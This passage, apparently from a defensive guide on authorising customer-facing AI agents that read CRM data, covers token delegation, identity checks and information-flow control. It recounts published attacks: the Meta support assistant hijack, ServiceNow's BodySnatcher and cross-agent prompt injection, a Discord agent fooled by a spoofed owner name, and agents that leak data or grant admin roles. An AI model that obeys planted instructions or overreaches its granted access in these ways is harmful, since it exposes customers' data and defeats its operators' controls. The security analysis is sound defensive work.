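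In Microsoft's system, a tool that uses the end user's credentials prompts the user to sign in and then runs with that user's access. Administrators can now require this. itelio, an IT company that reposted Microsoft's announcement, gives 25 August 2026 as the date of general availability and says the restriction is off by default. Once an administrator turns it on, every tool in the affected environment immediately requires a sign-in.

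The restriction works for chat agents, but agents that start from a schedule or an event fail under it because nobody is present to sign in. Microsoft states that all triggers must then involve an active user. The retailer therefore could not use the restriction in the same environment as its email agent. Reshmee's *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio* accordingly tells builders always to use the maker's credentials for autonomous agents, such as one that receives holiday queries by email and replies to them. It recommends treating the credentials as a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, with minimal privileges and continued monitoring.

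Salesforce's Agentforce runs an agent under different accounts depending on how people reach it. An agent for employees runs as the logged-in employee, with that person's access to objects, fields and records. A service agent on a public chat page or an email channel has no login to use, so it runs as a dedicated agent user that an administrator has set up. The service agent can access everything the agent user can, even data that the person typing could not access directly.

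A dedicated account is better than a maker's personal one because an administrator can remove a permission from it without stopping anyone from doing their job. But it doesn't solve the retailer's problem, because the account would still need access to all the orders.

### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

Current work on standards aims to let a system identify both the agent and the person it is working for. An ordinary OAuth token may identify only the person, so the CRM can't distinguish the employee's own requests from those of an agent using the employee's access. The OAuth Token Exchange standard (RFC 8693) provides a way to record both identities.

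Suppose an employee has signed in and asks the agent about an order. The agent's application sends the employee's token to an authorization server, along with a credential that proves the agent's own identity. The server returns a new token that names the employee as the subject and, in a field called "act", the agent as the actor. The new token can have a narrower scope than the original and expire sooner. When the agent calls the CRM with this token, the CRM can log both names and use them to calculate A ∩ R. The CRM has to do that calculation itself, and if it reads only the employee's name, it will still allow everything in R.

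Several proposals extend this to agents. Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed naming the agent in the access request, so that the user consents to that specific agent. The resulting token records the chain of delegation from the user, through the application, to the agent. Their draft expired in February 2026. Two months later, McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, noted that existing specifications still lacked a consistent way to represent delegated actors. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine several OAuth extensions to cover evidence of consent and delegation through more than one agent.

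*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing standards can do most of this without new protocols. It requires every agent to have a unique identifier and credentials that expire, and forbids giving the language model access to the credentials, since a prompt injection could make the model disclose them. Like the other proposals, it is an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months unless its authors renew it.

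NIST is working on the same problem. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to handle delegation when an agent acts "on behalf of" somebody, and how to bind the agent's identity to a human's. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference listing for November 2026, reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as planned. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that agent systems need fine-grained results from identity infrastructure that is still maturing.

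In October 2026, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. As summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they require every agent to have its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Preventing a confused deputy takes several principles together, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that don't depend on the model's judgement. The principles cover both consumer and enterprise uses, and NIST acknowledges that current standards don't meet all of them.

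None of this gives the retailer a name to put in the token when a stranger emails. Delegation requires someone who has authority and passes part of it on. In the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, a user must delegate authority before an agent can act for that user, and OAuth often obtains approval from a user who has already authenticated. The stranger has not authenticated and has no authority over the CRM to delegate.

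The authorization server could issue a token in the agent's name alone. This would be accurate, and AWS prescribes it for autonomous agents, but the session would then run with all of the agent's permissions, A. The server could instead name the guest account as the token's subject, but this would restore the nearly empty intersection, and every stranger would appear under the same name in the log. Or the application could request a token in the name of the customer whose address is in the email's "From" line. The CRM would then release that customer's orders to whoever wrote the email and log the request as the customer's.

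## How a session establishes who the requester is

The retailer can safely put a customer's name in a token only after its software has checked that the requester is that customer. Until then, the session should have access only to information that the retailer would give anyone who asked. Salesforce has published a detailed scheme for moving a session from unverified to verified.

### Public and private actions

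Salesforce divides an agent's tools, which it calls actions, into public and private ones. A public action returns public data and suits people who have not signed in. A private action returns nonpublic data or does something sensitive, such as creating, changing or deleting records. Public examples in the Salesforce training unit *Learn About Authentication for Subagents and Actions* include answering questions from help articles and giving out opening hours. Private examples include taking payments, cancelling appointments and requesting refunds.

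Firms will differ in which requests require an identity check. The training unit suggests that a healthcare company might require one before almost anything, while a car dealership's agent might require none. For the retailer, the returns policy is public and order status is private.

A customer-facing agent runs under its own account, so the code inside a private action must determine whether the requester may have the data. At a minimum, Salesforce says, such an action must require a verified customer identity and use that identity to limit all the data it accesses.

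### The verification step

Ready-made software for this comes with the product. Ozil (2025), in *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification*, demonstrates it with a fictional resort:

1. A guest asks for something private, such as a change to a booking, and the agent asks for the guest's email address or username.
2. An action emails the guest a one-time code.
3. The guest types the code into the conversation, and the agent passes it to a second action.
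4. The second action checks the code and confirms that the guest is a known customer.
5. If both checks succeed, the action sets two variables. One records that the session is verified, and the other holds the ID of the customer's record.

Filters then use the first variable to control which tools the agent has. Any resort guest can ask about activities, session times and the weather. The agent gets the tools for managing bookings and producing a personal schedule only after verification.

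The language model collects the address and relays the code, while ordinary software determines the result by comparing the codes and writing the variables. Salesforce calls it critical that the customer ID never comes from user-controlled input. If the model could fill in the ID, a requester would only have to get it to enter somebody else's.

Salesforce distinguishes verification by emailed code from authentication and leaves any stronger check to the firm that runs the agent. But its training unit calls the same emailed code "authentication", so a firm comparing products should look at what the check involves rather than what the vendor calls it.

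### Tying the identity to the session and the record

A verified session still needs limits, because a genuine customer can ask about someone else's order. Let v(s) be the customer ID that the verification software has stored for session s, and owner(o) the customer who placed order o. The action should return the order only under this condition:

release(s, o) ⇔ v(s) is set and owner(o) = v(s)

This adds the requester, whom the CRM's role check leaves out.

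In Salesforce's example of an order lookup, the action takes the customer ID from the stored variable and the order number from the requester. It looks up the customer and returns an error if the ID is empty or matches nobody. Otherwise it retrieves that customer's orders and picks out the one with the requested number. A customer who enters another customer's order number gets nothing, because the action searches only the customer's own orders. An action that checked only whether the session was verified would have returned the other customer's order.

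The application should accept a code only in the conversation that prompted it, and the verified status should end with that conversation. Suppose a stranger emails the retailer in a customer's name, and the retailer sends a code to the customer's address. The puzzled customer forwards the code to the retailer and asks what it is for. If the application then marks the customer's record as verified, the stranger's request may pass.

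Checking a requester's identity is harder by email than in a chat window. At the retailer, every message starts a new session, so the application has to store the unfinished check and match the reply to the original request. A short code also needs an expiry time and a limit on attempts, since a program could otherwise try all one million six-digit codes.

Every private action has to apply the condition, because the CRM will not catch an action that omits it. A single action that opens any record whose ID the requester supplies is enough to expose the other records. Salesforce prohibits developers from letting users supply generic record IDs, object names or field names to an action.

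### What an impostor would need

A code sent by email is one of several kinds of evidence a requester might offer. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest by what an impostor would need to fake each one.

| Evidence | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|
| A claimed name | The customer's name |
| An email address | The address, and perhaps a way to forge the sender line |
| Facts about an order | A receipt, a parcel label, leaked data or enough guesses |
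| A code sent to the address on file | Access to the customer's mailbox, or the customer's unwitting help |
| A full sign-in | The password and any second factor, or a device that is already signed in |

A name is almost no evidence of who a requester is, but it can have a large effect on what a model does. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested agents that read emails containing planted instructions. When the workspace contained named colleagues, so that the sender's name could match one of them, the agent leaked all 40 confidential items. When the researchers replaced the names with job titles, it leaked 19. The agent had only matched a name, although the paper describes it as verifying the sender's identity.

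In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester asked an agent on the chat service Discord for other people's information, and the agent refused. The tester then changed their display name to that of the agent's owner and opened a new private channel, where the agent had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. The agent accepted the tester as its owner and complied with requests to delete files and reassign administrator access. Users can edit their display names, so software should look up the account behind the name.

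An email address is slightly better evidence of identity, but many people know it, and anyone can type it into a chat window. Phone numbers have the same weakness. *CallShield* (2026), a proposal for authenticating callers, assumes that attackers can falsify the number the recipient sees.

Salesforce permits a firm to identify a requester by an email address plus a private piece of information for actions the firm considers too minor to need a code. Some facts about an order are less private than others. An order number, for example, may be printed on the packing slip, where a flatmate or a former partner can read it. The retailer might accept that risk when telling someone that a parcel is in Leeds, but it probably shouldn't when giving out a delivery address.

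Sending a code to the email address on file checks whether the requester can access that mailbox at the time of the request. An impostor can still pass by taking over the mailbox or persuading the customer to read out the code. The check also locks out honest customers who have lost access to the mailbox.

A full sign-in is the strongest evidence because it reuses the protections of the customer's account. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* describes three ways to use one in a conversation. An agent on a site for signed-in customers can use the existing login, an outside app can securely pass on the identity it has established, and some messaging channels can run a login through a provider such as Google. The retailer's inbox has none of these. Its agent could reply with a link to the order page, where the customer would sign in, but that doesn't help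 customers who bought without an account.

### Agents that check identity in conversation

Banks have long identified telephone callers by asking for personal details, and some tests now measure how voice agents handle this. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 voice agents as card support for a fictional bank. Simulated callers went through 100 scenarios three times with each agent, making 3,300 calls in all. A caller had to give the last four digits of a card, then a name and either the address or the phone number on file. The agent could look up the account to check the answers but was not to reveal anything until they matched.

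The agents were good at resisting direct attempts to skip the check. They handled 29 of 33 calls correctly when the caller claimed to have passed verification earlier, and 32 of 33 when the caller spoke a prompt injection aloud. They were much worse at keeping the answers secret. They handled 13 of 33 calls correctly when callers probed for which detail was wrong, and 11 of 33 in each of two other tests, where callers probed for a name or address or repeatedly failed verification.

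Telling a caller which detail is wrong makes guessing far easier. Suppose a bank asks for four card digits and a day and month of birth. There are 10,000 possibilities for the digits and 366 for the date, so an impostor who hears only "that doesn't match" may need up to 3,660,000 guesses. One who hears which detail failed can guess each separately and needs at most 10,366. The retailer's agent could make a similar mistake by telling a stranger that no customer has a certain email address. It should give the same reply whether or not the address is on file.

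Some calls may have failed for reasons other than a leak. A single language model graded the calls, with no human judgements to check it against, and the callers were synthetic. Six of the 11 agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that many newer ones outperform. Still, Meyer and colleagues report that agents which correctly refused to act for an unverified caller then said which detail was wrong.

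In that test the agent could see the correct answers while it judged the caller's. Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, tested agents with and without that access. They built voice agents for a bank, an IT help desk and a logistics firm, and had GPT-4o play attackers in conversations of up to ten turns. When the agents could read raw records, impostors got past authentication in 9.2% to 18.0% of attempts, depending on the model. When the agents could only query the records through an intermediary layer, without seeing them, the rate was zero for all seven models. Leaks of private data also fell to zero, from between 13.6% and 27.8%.

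Li and colleagues used models that are now old, and a language model judged which attacks had succeeded. When agents could read the records, human attackers were also better than automated ones at bypassing authentication. But the large drop has a plausible cause, since a model can't reveal or relax a check that happens outside it. The bank agent in *Aegis* passes the caller's phone number and security answer to a function, which returns a session token if both are correct. An impostor who has learned the right answer will still get through. Even with this identity check, attempts to gain extra privileges succeeded in 3.2% to 14.8% of cases.

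### The Instagram account takeovers

Moving the check out of the model helps only if the software performs it correctly. In 2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts through a support tool that sent password resets to whatever email address the requester supplied.

Krebs on Security (2026) described a video in which an attacker used a connection near the target's home town, asked to reset the account's password and opened a chat with Meta's AI support assistant. The attacker told the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code, which allowed the attacker to reset the password. The defaced accounts included that of the Obama White House.

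Meta confirmed the flaw in letters to state authorities. Its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general says that Meta discovered the problem on 31 May in High Touch Support, an AI-assisted account recovery system. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". According to Meta, a bug in a separate code path stopped the system from comparing the supplied address with the one on the account.

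The code in the video therefore proved only that the attacker controlled a mailbox they had chosen. A more suspicious model might have refused some of these requests, but a comparison in software would have stopped all of them. Meta has an interest in presenting the fault as an ordinary bug, though the public accounts of the attack are consistent with its explanation.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* list 20,225 people affected. That may be too high, because the count includes accounts whose owners may have used the tool to reset their own passwords, as SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains. The Maine filing dates the incident to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta found the flaw. Accounts with two-factor authentication withstood the attack because a new password alone was not enough to log in. Meta disabled the tool,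 cancelled the reset links and required extra authentication on accounts that might have been affected. It also removed the code path that had let the chatbot reset accounts, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026).

### BodySnatcher

A flaw in ServiceNow's software, publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-12420, let an outsider start with an unauthenticated message and gain access to an administrator's account. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found the flaw, named it BodySnatcher, and described it in AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*.

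ServiceNow's chatbot can receive messages from other services, such as Slack, so that employees can ask for help without logging in to ServiceNow. The outside service first proves that it is a permitted sender by presenting a secret, and ServiceNow then links the person who sent the message to a ServiceNow account.

New connections that ServiceNow shipped with its AI agents were weak at both points. Every customer's system had the same secret, so anyone who obtained it could send messages to any customer that had these connections active. The secret alone gave no special access, but the linking step required only an email address. An outsider who supplied an employee's address could continue the conversation as that employee, bypassing the customer's single sign-on and multi-factor authentication.

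AppOmni considered these two faults a fairly minor risk on their own. An outsider could send IT staff a message in an administrator's name but couldn't see the reply. The AI agents made the problem much worse. Costello found that the same route could start any active agent that the impersonated user had permission to run, even one that nobody had deployed to a chat channel. ServiceNow had also given customers an example agent that could create records in any table, including the tables of users and their roles.

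In Costello's demonstration, an outsider impersonated an administrator and had this agent create a new user and give that user the administrator role. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, and the outsider confirmed each one in the same unverified conversation. The outsider then set a password through the normal "forgot password" process and logged in as an administrator.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the shared secret and removing the example agent. ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts, while customers hosting their own had to install fixed versions of Now Assist AI Agents (5.1.18 or 5.2.19) and the Virtual Agent API (3.15.2 or 4.0.4). The public record, GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), appeared on 12 January. ServiceNow scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 under version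 4.0 of the standard severity scale, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.8 under version 3.1. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation in its assessment two days after publication.

AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow agents, and its claim that BodySnatcher is the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found is hard to test. Its practical advice is more useful. AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor when a system links an outside person to an account, because firms can build the same weakness into their own connections. The script that makes the link has to carry out the challenge, so changing the setting alone isn't enough. AppOmni also recommends disabling unused agents, because an active agent could be reached even when it wasn't deployed anywhere.

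### The identity behind the intersection

BodySnatcher undermines the rule that an agent should have only the permissions it shares with the requester. The system treated the outsider as an administrator, so it compared the agent's permissions with the administrator's. It applied the rule correctly but still let the agent create users and assign roles, because an administrator may do both.

Suppose an impostor can pass as any person in a set V. Over several sessions, the impostor can reach:

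A ∩ (the combined permissions of everyone in V)

A is again what the agent's own permissions allow. In BodySnatcher, V contained everyone whose email address an outsider could find or guess. Once V includes an administrator, the intersection may remove nothing from A.

If the retailer accepts a stated email address as proof, V can include all 50,000 customers. Under the intersection rule, each session would reveal only one customer's orders, but a program with a list of addresses could start a session for each address. Sending a code to the address on file reduces V to the customers whose mailboxes the impostor controls or whom the impostor can trick into handing over a code. If a firm can't check identity even that well, a fixed account with very few permissions is safer than the intersection, because a stranger who poses as an administrator gets no extra permissions.

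## How permitted actions combine into an unpermitted result

Roles and identity checks apply to one action at a time, but an agent's session usually contains several. An agent can make a series of tool calls that are each permitted but whose combined effect exceeds what the organisation meant to authorise. Chu (2026) calls this "semantic privilege escalation" in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*.

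If a₁, …, aₙ are the calls in a session and I is the intended scope for its requester, the definition is:

allowed(aᵢ) for every i, but effect(a₁, …, aₙ) ⊄ I

The CRM can check the first half against its own settings, but checking the second half requires somebody to have defined I. For the retailer, I contains only the status of the requester's own orders. Chu points out that such a sequence exploits no software vulnerability, so a firm that only looks for vulnerabilities may not find it.

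Intended scope can be hard to determine even when nobody is attacking. *OverAct* (2026), a study of agents that open more private data than a request needs, distinguishes between the tools a user's literal words call for and what the user would actually want. It measures only the first and doesn't claim that every extra call is unwelcome. A firm that serves strangers must also decide what to let a requester have, regardless of what the requester asks for or wants.

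### Why a call-by-call check misses the combination

The CRM's role check doesn't count reads or consider where the returned data will go, so it can't detect when a series of permitted calls produces an unpermitted result. An administrator can make the rule stricter, but the rule can still use only the information it receives.

How much more information a check needs depends on the violation. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a kind that software can detect by keeping a running total. An agent running on Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, was given a calendar task 60 times, with a limit on how much it could disclose in total. It went over the limit in 22 runs, although every action passed its own check. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose barely helped, leaving 20 failures. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented all the failures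 and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, so how often this happens depends on the model as well as the checks.

Other violations are invisible even in a complete record of one session. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal which times are free but not why the others are busy. In one run, a busy time holds an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same time holds a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so either offer looks correct by itself. The difference between them shows that the confidential reason affected the answer. The rule that the assistant has broken compares two runs, t and t′:

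if request(t) = request(t′) and permitted(t) = permitted(t′), then disclosed(t) = disclosed(t′)

Here, "permitted" information is what the assistant's purpose allows it to use. The rule compares runs with each other, and a single run always satisfies it because it is identical to itself. So a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation, however capable it is.

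Pandey and colleagues confirmed this using nine language models as judges. When the judges saw one step at a time, eight approved every step in all 30 trials, and the ninth blocked a step in three. When they saw both runs together, eight flagged the problem every time, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 trials. The scenarios were synthetic, and an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no such leak in 80 episodes, but the proof doesn't depend on how often agents misbehave.

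The retailer's agent would leak information in the same way if it replied differently to strangers depending on whether an email address was on file. Pandey and colleagues note that a firm can prevent such leaks by generating the answer only from information the requester is allowed to see, though the answer then lacks whatever the other information would have added.

### Reading, then disclosing

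In the shortest chain, the agent reads a record, which its role permits, and then emails the contents to someone, which its email tool permits. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) demonstrates attacks in which an agent discloses data through the arguments of a tool call, the values the model fills in, such as the text of an email. The paper distinguishes a call that is valid in form from one that the organisation permits for a particular task, purpose and destination. For example, an email containing another customer's address is valid in form even if the organisation doesn't permit the agent to send it.

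A list of approved tools doesn't stop an attack that uses an approved tool. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a file and calls a payment tool, both legitimate steps in its task. The attacker's influence appears only in a value in the payment call, so software has to check that value and where it came from.

Data can leak without an attacker. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) recounts a scenario from the OpenID Foundation in which a chief financial officer (CFO) runs an agent in a shared Slack channel. When a junior analyst asks about the pay budget, the agent retrieves the relevant spreadsheets with the CFO's permissions and posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's pay to everyone in the channel. The system checks whether the CFO can open the files, but not whether the other people in the channel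 can.

Kolhe proposes calculating the permissions that everyone in the audience shares and retrieving only what those permissions cover. When the retailer's agent replies to an unverified address, the audience is one unknown person, so the shared permissions cover only public information. Kolhe leads agent products at Okta, which sells authorization software, but the reasoning applies with any vendor's tools.

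### Identifiers that open the next record

Internal record IDs give a CRM some accidental protection because outsiders rarely know them. An agent with a search tool removes that protection. Suppose a stranger emails the retailer knowing only a customer's name. The agent searches for the name, finds the customer's record ID, and uses it to open the record and its list of orders. One order shows a delivery address. If the agent then searches for that address, it finds the customer's partner and can open the partner's orders too. Salesforce's ban on record IDs supplied by users doesn't prevent this, because the agent found each ID itself.

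*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes that information an agent reads while working may supply the identifiers and facts needed to complete an existing task, but may not add operations, targets, recipients or a wider scope. Under this rule, the agent could use a customer number to find an order that a verified customer asked about, but it couldn't search for other people at the same address, because they would be new targets.

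Under the rule, authority comes from the user's original request. An unverified requester has no authority over anyone's order, so the rule can keep the agent from moving on to the partner but can't justify opening the first customer's record.

### Extracting 50,000 records with 500 emails

Many small disclosures can add up to a copy of the database. Assume that the retailer's agent will put up to 100 customer records in one reply. A stranger who asks for a different part of the customer list each time needs:

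50,000 records ÷ 100 records per reply = 500 emails

A program that sends one email a minute would send 500 emails in 8 hours and 20 minutes. That is the minimum number needed, and it is enough only if no record appears in more than one reply. If each reply instead contained 100 records chosen at random, the program would need about 1,150 emails to obtain 90% of the database.

During this extraction, the agent's read-only role works as the administrator configured it, and the account changes no records. The CRM's log shows 50,000 permitted reads by an account set up to read records.

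A running total within each session, like the one in Pandey and colleagues' test, would not catch this, because each email starts a new session and resets the total to zero. Counting by sender doesn't help much, because an unverified requester can use a new address for every message. The retailer would have to count across all sessions. If it normally answers 250 emails a day and opens one record for each, the extraction involves as many reads as 200 ordinary days, which should be easy to notice, though a requester could spread the emails over months.

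If the application returned at most one record per reply instead of 100, the same extraction would take 50,000 emails. The agent's instructions may already tell it not to list other customers, but that relies on the model's judgement, which was unreliable in Huang and colleagues' tests of older models.

### Copying private data to a readable place

An agent can disclose data without sending a message. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes an exploit involving a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The connector let an agent open private projects, propose changes to code, and read public reports that anyone could file. An attacker could file a report containing instructions, and an agent that followed them would copy private information into a proposed change that the attacker could read.

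The retailer would create a similar route if it let its agent add notes to support tickets that customers can view on its website. Planted text could lead the agent to copy one customer's details into another customer's ticket. If the retailer monitored only outgoing email, it would not see the disclosure.

### Recruiting another agent in ServiceNow

AppOmni demonstrated such a chain in a study of ServiceNow, which The Hacker News (2025) reported in November. Aaron Costello, who also found BodySnatcher, examined agent discovery, a feature that lets an agent find another agent to help with a request it can't complete alone. One background component assigns tasks to agents, and another searches for the most suitable agent on the team.

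ServiceNow's defaults made this possible without an administrator deliberately choosing it. Both language models available for these conversations supported discovery. Agents deployed to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team, and publishing an agent made it discoverable to the others.

Costello deployed several agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One of ServiceNow's ready-made agents read and categorised support tickets. Another could read, create and update records in a large group of tables. He also created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. That user filed a ticket with planted instructions in its description for agents to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own ticket, with help from other agents if needed.

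When the administrator set the first agent to work on the user's ticket, the agents carried out the instructions. The user could then read the restricted text in a ticket they were allowed to open. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was active throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where email was enabled, to send data out of the system.

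The agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who started the session, so restricting them to the requester's permissions would have achieved little. The administrator may both read the restricted ticket and update the user's ticket. Recruiting the second agent added tools the first lacked. If the second agent had run as a fixed account with a wider role, it would also have added that role's permissions. The retailer would face this risk if its public support agent joined the same team as an internal refunds agent, unless the refunds agent's own access controls rejected the call.

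AppOmni recommends making a person approve each call that changes records or sends email. In BodySnatcher the outsider gave the approval, so this helps only if the approval must come from someone other than an unverified requester. AppOmni also recommends splitting agents into teams that each contain only what one task needs. Planted text might still redirect an agent, but the agent could recruit only from its own small team. AppOmni sells monitoring for ServiceNow agents, and its demonstration in a test environment shows only that the chain was possible. MIT's AI Agent Index accordingly classes the study as risk research rather than an incident.

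### Who may open data and where it may go

The weakness behind these chains is much older than language models. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) observed that most access control mechanisms govern immediate access to an object and ignore the paths information can take afterwards. Her model separates the right to access information from the right to pass it on.

Every object in the model has a security class. The statement A → B means that information in class A may flow to class B, and A ⊕ B is the class of anything made by combining the two. If a program uses objects a₁, …, aₙ to produce something that it stores in b, the flow is secure only if:

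class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b)

The flow relation is transitive, so if A → B and B → C, then A → C. The combined class A ⊕ B is the lowest class that both A and B may flow into. With a few further assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class above both and a highest class below both.

A transitive flow rule solves part of the problem of combined actions. If the rule permits moving data from a to b and from b to c, it must also permit moving it directly from a to c, so a session gains nothing by copying through b. Denning showed that a sequence is then secure whenever each of its steps is secure. Software can therefore catch many chains by checking one step at a time, provided that each check uses the class of the data as well as the account's permission to perform the operation.

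The retailer could define a text's class as the set of customers whose private details it contains. Combining two texts produces a text whose set includes everyone from both. A text may go to a mailbox only if the mailbox's owner may see private details about everyone in the text's set. The table applies this rule to an unverified address and to Ana, a verified customer.

| Reply contains | Class of the reply | To an unverified address | To Ana |
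|---|---|---|---|
| The returns policy | No customers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ana's order | Ana | Refused | Allowed |
| Ana's and Ben's orders | Ana and Ben | Refused | Refused |

This rule would stop the 500-email extraction at the first reply. In ServiceNow, a similar rule would prevent restricted text from being copied into a ticket that the low-privileged user could read, even though the administrator is allowed to edit both tickets.

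However, the lattice doesn't limit how much information a recipient may receive. If several pieces of information may each flow to a recipient, so may their combination. A support employee who may see any customer's record may therefore receive all 50,000. In Denning's example, a database can have separate controls on names, salaries and name-salary pairs, but anyone who may receive both names and salaries may also receive the pairs. A firm that wants to allow access to individual records but prevent bulk copying also needs to count the records each employee receives.

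Labels are also hard to apply when information affects an action without being copied. Denning's example is a program that sets b to zero only if a is zero. If b was not zero beforehand and hasn't changed, an observer learns that a is not zero, although the program never copied a to b. The scheduling assistant similarly reveals the confidential interview when it offers a different slot.

One remedy is to give the whole session a class that covers everything it has read and to apply that class to everything it writes. This catches indirect influence, but once the agent has opened Ben's record, it can't tell a stranger the shop's opening hours. Pandey and colleagues likewise object that blocking everything an agent discloses after a private read also blocks compliant disclosures. *The Claws in Plain Sight* instead uses a counterfactual test to distinguish the influence of protected data from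 ordinary variation in the model's output. Several systems now track information flow through agents, and some reduce a session's permissions as it reads.

Denning concluded that a practical system needs both access control and flow control. Flow control does not cover a rule about who may run a program, for example, because that rule has nothing to do with where data goes.

### The lethal trifecta as a practical test

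Few firms will label every field in a CRM before they deploy an agent. Willison offers a test that needs no labels. He calls the following combination the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

If an agent can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out, an attacker can easily trick it into fetching private data and sending it to the attacker, according to Willison. He calls email an ideal source of untrusted content because anyone can write to the agent. The agent can send data out through any web request, including one that loads an image, as in a published attack on Salesforce's Agentforce.

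The retailer's agent meets all three conditions in normal use because it can read the CRM, receives messages from strangers, and replies to them. In a later post, Willison (2025) argued that removing one of the three conditions is the only reliable way to prevent this kind of theft, and that the outbound channel is generally the easiest to remove. He rejected filters that stop 99% of attacks because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

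Removing the outbound channel is harder for a support agent because its job is to answer people, and it has to read their messages to do that. The retailer could instead withhold private data until it has verified the requester.

The test is useful because a firm can apply it in a few minutes, but it covers only theft. An agent that can delete records or assign roles can do serious damage without sending anything out. The test also gives the same result for an agent that can read one customer's record as for one that can read 50,000.

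A firm should apply the test to every group of agents that can call on one another. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem on Android phones, where one app can read a user's credentials and another can use the internet. Together they can steal the credentials, though neither could alone. Two agents on one ServiceNow team could likewise meet all three of Willison's conditions together, even if neither did alone.

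### Whether anything has escalated

Authors disagree about whether to call these chains privilege escalation. The traditional meaning is fairly narrow. Ji and colleagues describe vertical escalation, in which an ordinary user exploits a flaw to gain an administrator's rights, and horizontal escalation, in which the user reaches another user's resources. They extend the term to any action an agent takes beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's intent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, similarly applies the term to an agent that uses permissions beyond what the organisation intended for a task.

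The other view is that the agent never gained a permission, so the fault lies in the permissions it already had. Kolhe writes that the finance chief's agent worked exactly as designed and that the authorization model failed. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour in AppOmni's tests was intended, and Costello agreed that it came from default settings, not a bug in the AI. Obsidian Security (2026), another security vendor, still calls this "escalation" but says that it involves no exploit. It says that an agent has its creator's access and that anyone who can prompt the agent borrows it.

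Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the result with different baselines. Obtaining 50,000 customer records far exceeds the stranger's own permissions, which allow access to none, but it is within the permissions of the agent's account. The retailer's intended scope is a better baseline than either, and the agent exceeds it as soon as it discloses one other customer's order.

Ji and colleagues' definition doesn't quite cover this case. They acknowledge that T(q) is often unknown in advance, and it also depends on what the user asks for. If a stranger asks for 100 customers' details, then reading and sending those details is the minimum needed to fulfil the request. Under the definition, the session would be proper unless somebody limited what the stranger may ask for.

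A firm that calls the chain an escalation will look for a way to detect and block the sequence while the agent is running. Ji and colleagues built a monitor that follows information between agents and tools, and they report that it blocked every attack in their benchmarks. Someone still has to turn the intended scope into rules about which paths such a monitor should forbid.

If the firm decides that nothing escalated, it will change the agent's permissions or limit who can use it. This is often cheaper and works even against sequences that nobody anticipated. But ordinary access reviews may miss the problem because, as Obsidian Security points out, they examine who holds permissions, not who can reach an identity that holds them. A review of the retailer's agent should therefore record that anyone with an email address can start it.

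Whether a vendor classes a problem as a vulnerability or as intended behaviour can also determine who has to act. ServiceNow treated BodySnatcher as a vulnerability and fixed it within a week, but it treated agent discovery as intended behaviour and clarified its documentation, which left customers to change their own settings. A firm waiting for a patch may never get one if the vendor believes the product is working correctly.

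The view that nothing escalated is the more accurate description of what happened in the retailer's CRM, and it should prompt the retailer to remove any permission the agent doesn't need. But the agent's fixed role has to cover every customer, so the retailer also needs limits that depend on who started the session, what the agent has read and where the answer will go.

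## Published cases in email- and form-driven agents

Since 2025, security researchers have repeatedly shown that text sent by a stranger, either by email or through a public web form, can make a commercial agent hand over CRM data. These are demonstrations rather than known thefts, and most of the researchers sell security for agents. However, they used real products, and the vendors changed them in response.

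### The Copilot Studio agent that any email could start

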